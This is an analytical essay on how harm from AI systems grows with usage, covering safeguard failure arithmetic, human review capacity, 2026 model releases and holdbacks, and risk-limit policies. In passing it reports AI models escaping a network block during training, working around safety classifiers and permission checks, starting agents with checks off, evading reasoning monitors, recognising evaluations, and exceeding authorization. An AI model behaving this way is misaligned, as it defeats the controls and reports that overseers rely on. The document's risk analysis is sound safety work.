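The safeguard is under repair for about half a per cent of the year, and at 10,000 demands nearly all the harm occurs during those repairs. For a running plant, the analyst should add r × d × m to the formula, where m is the average repair time in years. This term grows in proportion to use, without limit.

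Anthropic's internal monitor blocked about 28 actions an hour in August 2026. If it had failed for an hour while the agents kept working, about 28 actions that it would normally block would have gone ahead. Heavy use also makes such a fault easier to find, because an hour with no blocked actions would strongly suggest that the monitor had stopped working.

### Persistent faults and random misses in AI safeguards

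The levelling-off applies to safeguards that either work or don't. A permission limit that someone has switched off by mistake lets every forbidden command through until someone switches it back on. A monitor whose alerts go to a former employee fails in the same way, and backups, logs and emergency stops can too.

Other safeguards miss at random. An engineer who overlooks one destructive command in ten may miss one and catch the next, and telling her about a miss doesn't bring her miss rate to zero. Each demand is a new chance to fail, so the basic product holds and ten times as many demands cause ten times as much harm.

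Either kind of safeguard can have the same overall failure rate. If each night's copy had an independent 5 per cent chance of being unusable, the backup would also fail one time in twenty, but ten demands a year would cause 0.5 losses instead of 0.09. The company can find out which kind it has by repeating a failed test on the next night's copy. If that copy fails too, the fault is probably persistent, because an independent copy would be bad only one time in twenty.

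Many safeguards fail in both ways. Suppose a monitor misses 1 per cent of harmful actions at random and also breaks down 0.1 times a year, with a yearly test and quick repairs. With ten harmful actions a year, each weakness causes about 0.1 harms a year. With 1,000, the random misses cause 10 harms a year and the breakdowns still cause about 0.1. A company that expects heavy use should therefore work on the miss rate first.

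Harm from the mistakes of an AI classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden, may or may not grow in step with use. A classifier may miss 5 per cent of harmful commands because it never recognises commands written in a certain way. Harm then grows in step with use as long as that share stays the same and nobody updates the classifier. If the developer corrects the classifier after the first miss, the weakness causes only one harm. But an attacker who finds the weakness first can write every command that way, which raises the miss rate for that attacker to 100 per cent.

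### Safeguards with limited capacity

Reviewers' hours are limited, so harm can also grow faster than use. Suppose a company's staff can review 10,000 items a year, such as changes to its software, and miss 10 per cent of the harmful items they review. One item in 1,000 is harmful. With 10,000 items, the staff review them all and miss one of the ten harmful ones. With 20,000 items, they can review only half. They miss one of the ten harmful items in that half and never see the ten in the other half. Harms rise from 1 to 11 a year when use doubles.

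With N for the number of items, C for the review capacity, h for the chance that an item is harmful and m for the miss rate, the number of harms once N exceeds C is:

harms per year = h × m × C + h × (N − C)

Below capacity, each extra 1,000 items add 0.1 harms. Above it, they add a whole one.

| Items per year | Harmful items | Harms per year | Overall failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 10% |
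| 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 12,000 | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 40,000 | 40 | 31 | 78% |

The company could not predict the jump from its records. As it grew from 5,000 to 10,000 items, harms doubled with use, so an analyst who extended that trend would forecast two harms for 20,000 items. But growing 20 per cent beyond capacity is enough to triple the harms.

The calculation assumes that the staff review as carefully as before and let the rest through unread. They could instead hurry through all 20,000 items, which would lead to fewer than 11 harms if they missed less than 55 per cent of the harmful ones. They could also use a quick sort to choose which half to review. If the sort put 80 per cent of the harmful items in that half, the staff would miss 1.6 of those 16 and let the other 4 through unread, for a total of 5.6 harms.

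The company could also require a review before any item goes through. Harms would then stay at one a year, but half the items would never leave the queue. A company that bought a better AI model to get more work done has a strong reason to reject that option.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines pull requests at a software company. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI coding tools to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

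By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
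| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Commented review therefore behaved much like a safeguard with fixed capacity. If the shares and the total are measured from the same starting point, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11).

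The 90th-percentile time to finish a pull request rose during 2025, peaked at about 66 hours, and fell in early 2026. But pull requests that received a human review with comments were still slower than before the push for more output. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by routing work around human reviewers, rather than by making the reviews faster.

The effect on risk depends on how many dangerous changes the automated tools stop. Suppose human reviewers stop 90 per cent of the dangerous changes they look at, even when they write no comment, and the tools stop none. The share of dangerous changes that get through would rise from 20 to 39 per cent, and with 3.1 times as many pull requests, harms would rise sixfold. For harms to rise only in proportion to pull requests, the tools would have to stop about two thirds of the dangerous changes they examine, assuming that their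 mistakes are unrelated to those of the human reviewers. Researchers are only beginning to evaluate such tools, according to He and colleagues.

The cause seems to be the volume of work more than leniency towards AI. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review and received about 9 per cent more human comments. The researchers could not tell how much improvements in models had contributed to the volume. Output seemed to rise as much after a made-up release date, in a month without a launch, as it did after the real releases.

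Studies of public code repositories agree only in part. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted by contributor. This suggests that a few prolific contributors, whose work gets little review, account for much of the gap. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments on average than those written by people. People can comment more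 on the changes they read while reading a smaller share of them, as happened at He and colleagues' company.

### What flat revert rates show

Despite the thinner review, the company's usual measures of quality barely changed. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. Developers opened more pull requests to fix bugs in the week after merging AI-written code, but pull requests for new features rose by nearly the same margin.

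This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If reviewers had started approving many changes that immediately broke the product, colleagues would have reverted them, and the revert share would have risen.

The share of changes that were reverted stayed flat, but the number of reverts grew because the total number of changes grew. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated factor of 1.4, and the company had about 1.5 times as many active developers, so it was probably undoing about twice as many changes as before.

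The revert share also leaves out flaws that nobody notices, and people who read less code probably notice fewer flaws. Suppose 1,000 pull requests include 40 flawed ones, and colleagues find and revert half of them. The revert share is 2 per cent. Later, 3,100 pull requests include 186 flawed ones, and colleagues revert only a third of them. The share is still 2 per cent, but the number of flawed changes left in the product has risen from 20 to 124.

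Developers may also correct flawed changes instead of undoing them, since an AI tool can write a correction in minutes. At the company, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. A rise in new flaws could therefore increase fixes without changing the revert share.

Rare, serious flaws are even less visible in these figures. A security weakness can sit in a program for years before someone exploits it, and AI-written code became the majority only in the last months of the study. Reverting the code also doesn't restore data it has deleted or undo a leak.

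Flat revert rates also fit a less alarming explanation, that the human reviews never stopped many flaws and the company lost little by doing fewer of them. In the example where staff can review 10,000 items, if they missed 90 per cent of the harmful items they reviewed, 9 harms would get through at 10,000 items and 19 at 20,000, which is close to proportional growth. Harm jumps sharply only if the reviews the company drops were effective. The company could test this by planting flaws and comparing how many the commented reviews, the silent approvals and the automated tools each caught.

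## Restricting access and setting yearly risk limits

People usually use better models more, but they may have less access to a model that its developer considers dangerous. The developer can delay the release, limit the dangerous abilities to vetted customers, or pause training. These measures reduce exposure, and OpenAI and Anthropic used all three between them in 2026.

### Models held back in 2026

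OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, requires extra safeguards for models that reach a High or Critical capability level. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. By 1 September it had decided that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to open the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first and to more defenders later, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

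OpenAI also slowed its training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September a model in training got past a network block and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

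Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the problems were how well the model stayed within its authorization and how it told users what it had done.

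Anthropic took a different approach and released one model in two versions. It introduced the first pair in June 2026 in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Anthropic passed riskier requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. The next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in software, but requests to write attacks that exploit them go to an Opus model, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

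The two versions have the same capability but different users and tasks, so a risk model needs a separate line for each. A request passed to a weaker model still counts as a task, but the model handling it has less ability to do harm.

### Changes since October 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's paying subscribers got it immediately, along with a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both models are rated Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI tightened their default restrictions. The company concedes that these restrictions block some legitimate research and make the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

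In OpenAI's own test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, against 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol succeeded in 50.5 per cent and costs a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra. Price therefore does little to keep this ability from attackers, so exposure depends almost entirely on access restrictions.

Security specialists have meanwhile gained more access. On 5 November OpenAI introduced a separate model for them, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, through its Daybreak programme. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest Mythos model is still only for vetted organisations, but security teams can now apply for it through a standing programme. It also costs 20 per cent less than Mythos 5 did.

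Delaying a release reduces exposure less than it may seem. If use of a model grows fivefold a year after release, a two-month delay lowers use at any later date by about 24 per cent (5^(−2/12) ≈ 0.76). Customers also keep using the older model until the release, so the delay prevents only the difference in harm between the two models.

### Refused users and open models

Refusing an attacker prevents harm only if the attacker doesn't succeed by other means. Suppose 100 people a year would attack a company with a new model's help and 20 of them would succeed. The developer refuses them all. Forty give up, and 60 turn to a weaker model that gives them a 10 per cent chance of success instead of 20. Six attacks succeed, so the refusal prevents 14.

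Open-weight models are the hardest to restrict, because anyone can download one and run it where its developer can't refuse a request or close an account. Epoch AI has estimated that they trail the best closed models by about four months. If that lag applies to hacking, the 60 attackers would have a model as good as the restricted one after four months, and 12 of them a year would succeed. In that case, the refusal would prevent about 10 of the 20 successful attacks in its first year. The lag for hacking may differ from the lag for general ability.

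Rivals can shorten the lag by distillation, training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic reports that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts and calls the practice a safety risk, because whoever trains the copy can release it without adequate safeguards. Anthropic has blocked one common distillation technique for new accounts on its developer service.

Four months can still help defenders. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra found unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. If the vendors fix these flaws before attackers' models can find them, the conditional failure probability falls for everyone who installs the update.

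Models also do not refuse every forbidden request. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into forbidden cyber assistance, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The share that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41 to 8.5 per cent, so a fivefold rise in attempts would cancel the gain. An attacker can also try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time. A persistent attacker's later attempts are probably less likely to work, because OpenAI has made its safeguards better at connecting separate conversations and refuses more requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

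### Use inside the companies

A developer that withholds a model from the public usually keeps using it internally. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved versions of OpenAI's models that were never released to the public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the attack to an aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't on board.

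Internal exposure can also grow faster than public use. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code rose a hundredfold in six months, which at a steady pace would mean doubling about every four weeks. OpenAI's two training pauses totalled 25 days, or 7 per cent of a year, and applied to training and evaluation rather than to all internal work.

OpenAI has since begun requiring a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before its release, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It trains its frontier models without live internet access. Once employees start using a model, however, they can give it access to the wider internet, the company's messages and its code, IT之家 reports. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour, on monitoring, and on a control system that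 can stop research tasks within 35 seconds of an instruction.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers. Monitoring can grow with use as long as OpenAI pays for the computing power, whereas human reviewers' hours could not grow with use in the example of a company that can review only 10,000 items a year. But the monitors may become less effective as models improve. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some of the monitors that read a model's reasoning.

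### A limit per task and a limit per year

The fictional software company permanently loses data 0.05 times a year in 50,000 tasks, or once per million tasks. Its managers could set a limit of one loss per million tasks or a limit of 0.05 losses a year. At present the two are equivalent. If use grows tenfold, the limit per task allows 0.5 losses a year, while the yearly limit requires a tenfold fall in harm per task:

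permitted harm per task = yearly limit ÷ tasks per year

The company could achieve this tenfold reduction by lowering the harmful-action probability from one in 5,000 to one in 50,000, lowering the conditional failure probability from 0.005 to 0.0005, or dividing each by about 3.2. It would have to make further cuts as use kept growing. If use grew fivefold a year, harm per task would have to fall by 80 per cent every year, leaving it 125 times lower after three years.

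The two limits also need different amounts of evidence. With N tasks a year and a yearly limit of L, the permitted rate is L/N per task. By the rule of three, the company needs 3N/L tasks without an event to show that it meets this rate. Collecting them takes 3/L years, whatever N is.

| Tasks per year | Losses per year at one per million tasks | Clean years needed to show one per million | Rate that keeps losses at 0.05 a year | Clean years needed to show that lower rate |
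|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.05 | 60 | 1 in 1 million | 60 |
| 500,000 | 0.5 | 6 | 1 in 10 million | 60 |
| 5,000,000 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 in 100 million | 60 |

Wider use makes it easier to verify a limit per task, but not a yearly limit. No company can wait 60 years to verify a yearly limit directly, so it has to measure the frequency of destructive commands and the probability that safeguards fail separately. With 500,000 tasks a year and one destructive command in every 50,000 tasks, it would record about ten such commands a year. It could estimate the failure probability by planting harmless imitations of these commands and by testing whether backups can be restored.

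Anthropic's system card gives a measured rate per use. During internal use, Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very occasionally started other agents with the checks off. Anthropic found such cases in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions (individual model responses) it monitored, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task. At that upper limit, there would be 100 cases in a million completions and 100,000 in a billion.

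Like a limit per task, a yearly limit for each company allows total losses to rise as more companies use AI. If a thousand companies each keep to a limit of 0.05 data losses a year, the total can still reach 50 a year. To hold the total steady, a developer would have to set one limit for all its customers combined, or a regulator would have to set one for all developers combined.

A fixed yearly limit can also prevent use that makes people safer. Waymo's cars have less than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers in the same areas. If the cars drove 100 million miles a year instead of 10 million, their injury crashes would rise from about 7 to 71, but people driving those 100 million miles would have had about 391. A limit of 7 crashes a year would prevent the extra driving. Where AI replaces riskier human work, the limit should therefore apply to the net change in harm.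 If nobody would have attempted an attack without AI, all of its harm should count.

### Volume in current rules

Current rules mostly start from capability, but several leave room for an estimate of volume.

| Rule | Main test | Where volume could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability thresholds | Regular risk reports |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High and Critical capability levels | The likelihood of severe harm in deployment |
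| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Possible damage from a single incident | Reassessment at least every six months |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 3.3 | State-of-the-art modelling of systemic risk | The developer's choice of risk model |

Anthropic's policy, now in its third version, defines its thresholds by what a model could help someone do. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts someone would need to develop a new weapon. Neither definition depends on how many people use the model. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 reached only CB-1.

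Anthropic accepts that the risks change as people deploy models "in more and different contexts". In its August 2026 risk report, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents, not heavier use. Readers can't tell from a rating such as "low" how many tasks a year it is based on, so they can't tell whether it would still hold if that number rose tenfold.

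OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to the basic equation. The company commits to evaluating how likely severe harms are "in the context of deployment", taking its safeguards into account. Any sound estimate of that likelihood has to include the number of users. But the standard for release is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI does not define that standard as a number of events per year.

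OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU Code. OpenAI notes in it that this framework and the company's earlier one may define catastrophic risk differently. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the new framework covers foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. A thousand incidents of $5 million each would cause $5 billion of damage in total, but none would meet the property damage threshold.

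Blockport also reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. It has to revise a report sooner if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. If use grew fivefold a year, it would more than double in six months, but that growth alone might not prompt an earlier review.

The EU Code requires developers of the most advanced models to model and estimate systemic risks, but it does not define "state of the art", as Jackson and colleagues point out. A developer could therefore model risk by multiplying the number of attempts by their chance of success, or by assessing only whether misuse is possible. Regulators could resolve this by requiring developers to state the number of tasks or attempts behind each estimate.

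In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It hopes this documentation will eventually be as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, but it admits that this is hard to achieve for AI.

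### Capability thresholds or limits on expected harm

A developer can test a model's capability before release, but to limit expected harm it must also forecast how many people will use the model and for what. Revenue grew at such different rates per point of capability at OpenAI and Anthropic that a ten-point improvement could multiply exposure by 2.2 or by 6.6. A forecast of use could therefore be wrong by a factor of three, apart from any error in the estimated probability of harm.

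Thresholds also suit catastrophes that could happen only once, where attempts after the first success hardly matter. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of intolerable risk to the bans on chemical and biological weapons, which rest on the view that some risks should be prohibited whatever the benefits. A yearly limit on expected harm would instead allow a small chance of such a catastrophe every year.

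A capability threshold is a poor guide to how widely a developer should release a model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same underlying capability, so the difference in risk comes entirely from their safeguards and users. A model just below a threshold may cause more harm than one just above it if the first has a hundred million users and the second has a hundred. OpenAI also has no level above Critical. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are both rated Critical, although the newer model broke into the test browser much more often.

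A developer can use a threshold to decide which models need safeguards before anyone outside the company uses them, and then an estimate of yearly harm to decide how fast to add users. Both depend on tests that models may be learning to recognise. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did. If a model behaves better during tests, the measured harm per task and the yearly estimate will both be too low by the same factor. Records from real use are less prone to this error, which is a reason to release a model gradually.

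### Staged release and usage caps

A staged release directly limits the frequency of initiating events, because the developer caps how many tasks people can set before it adds more users. By the rule of three, a developer that has seen no harmful actions in n tasks should be prepared for up to 3m/n of them in a next stage of m tasks.

A tenfold expansion after a clean record could therefore bring 30 harmful actions. If each stage has only as many tasks as all the earlier stages combined, the number stays at three. A developer that starts with 1,000 tasks and doubles the total at each stage passes a million after ten more stages. If a harmful action does occur, the developer can estimate the rate directly and slow the expansion.

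This works only if early users resemble later ones. OpenAI's first testers of Astra's cyber abilities and Anthropic's vetted organisations are mostly defenders. Their records can show how often the model exceeds its authority during security work, but provide almost no evidence about anonymous users who want to attack someone.

A usage cap sets a maximum number of tasks:

cap = yearly limit ÷ harm per task

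The software company's agent causes one loss per million tasks, so a limit of 0.05 expected losses a year would cap its use at 50,000 tasks a year. If the agent improved and caused fewer losses per task, the company could raise the cap in proportion.

A usage cap has to be measured in the same unit as the harm. A cap on tokens lets users do more tasks whenever a model becomes more efficient. OpenAI claims that the GPT-6.2 models give better results with less output text, so subscribers can complete more tasks within their plans' usage limits. Developers set most token caps to ration computing power, and they have no reason to lower them for safety when efficiency improves.

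A single cap on all tasks may also reduce harm less than expected, because people give up their least valuable tasks first. Suppose a company cuts its tasks from 100,000 to 50,000 but keeps all 5,000 that involve customers' money. If only those 5,000 can cause serious harm, the cap prevents none of it. A separate cap on those tasks would work, provided the company can recognise them before the agent starts them.

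Caps on individual accounts are weakest against attackers. With a limit of 100 tasks a day per account, someone with a thousand fake accounts can still run 100,000 tasks a day. Vetting each customer before granting access, as Anthropic does for Mythos, makes such a cap much harder to evade, but the hundreds of millions of people who use a free chatbot would be difficult to vet.
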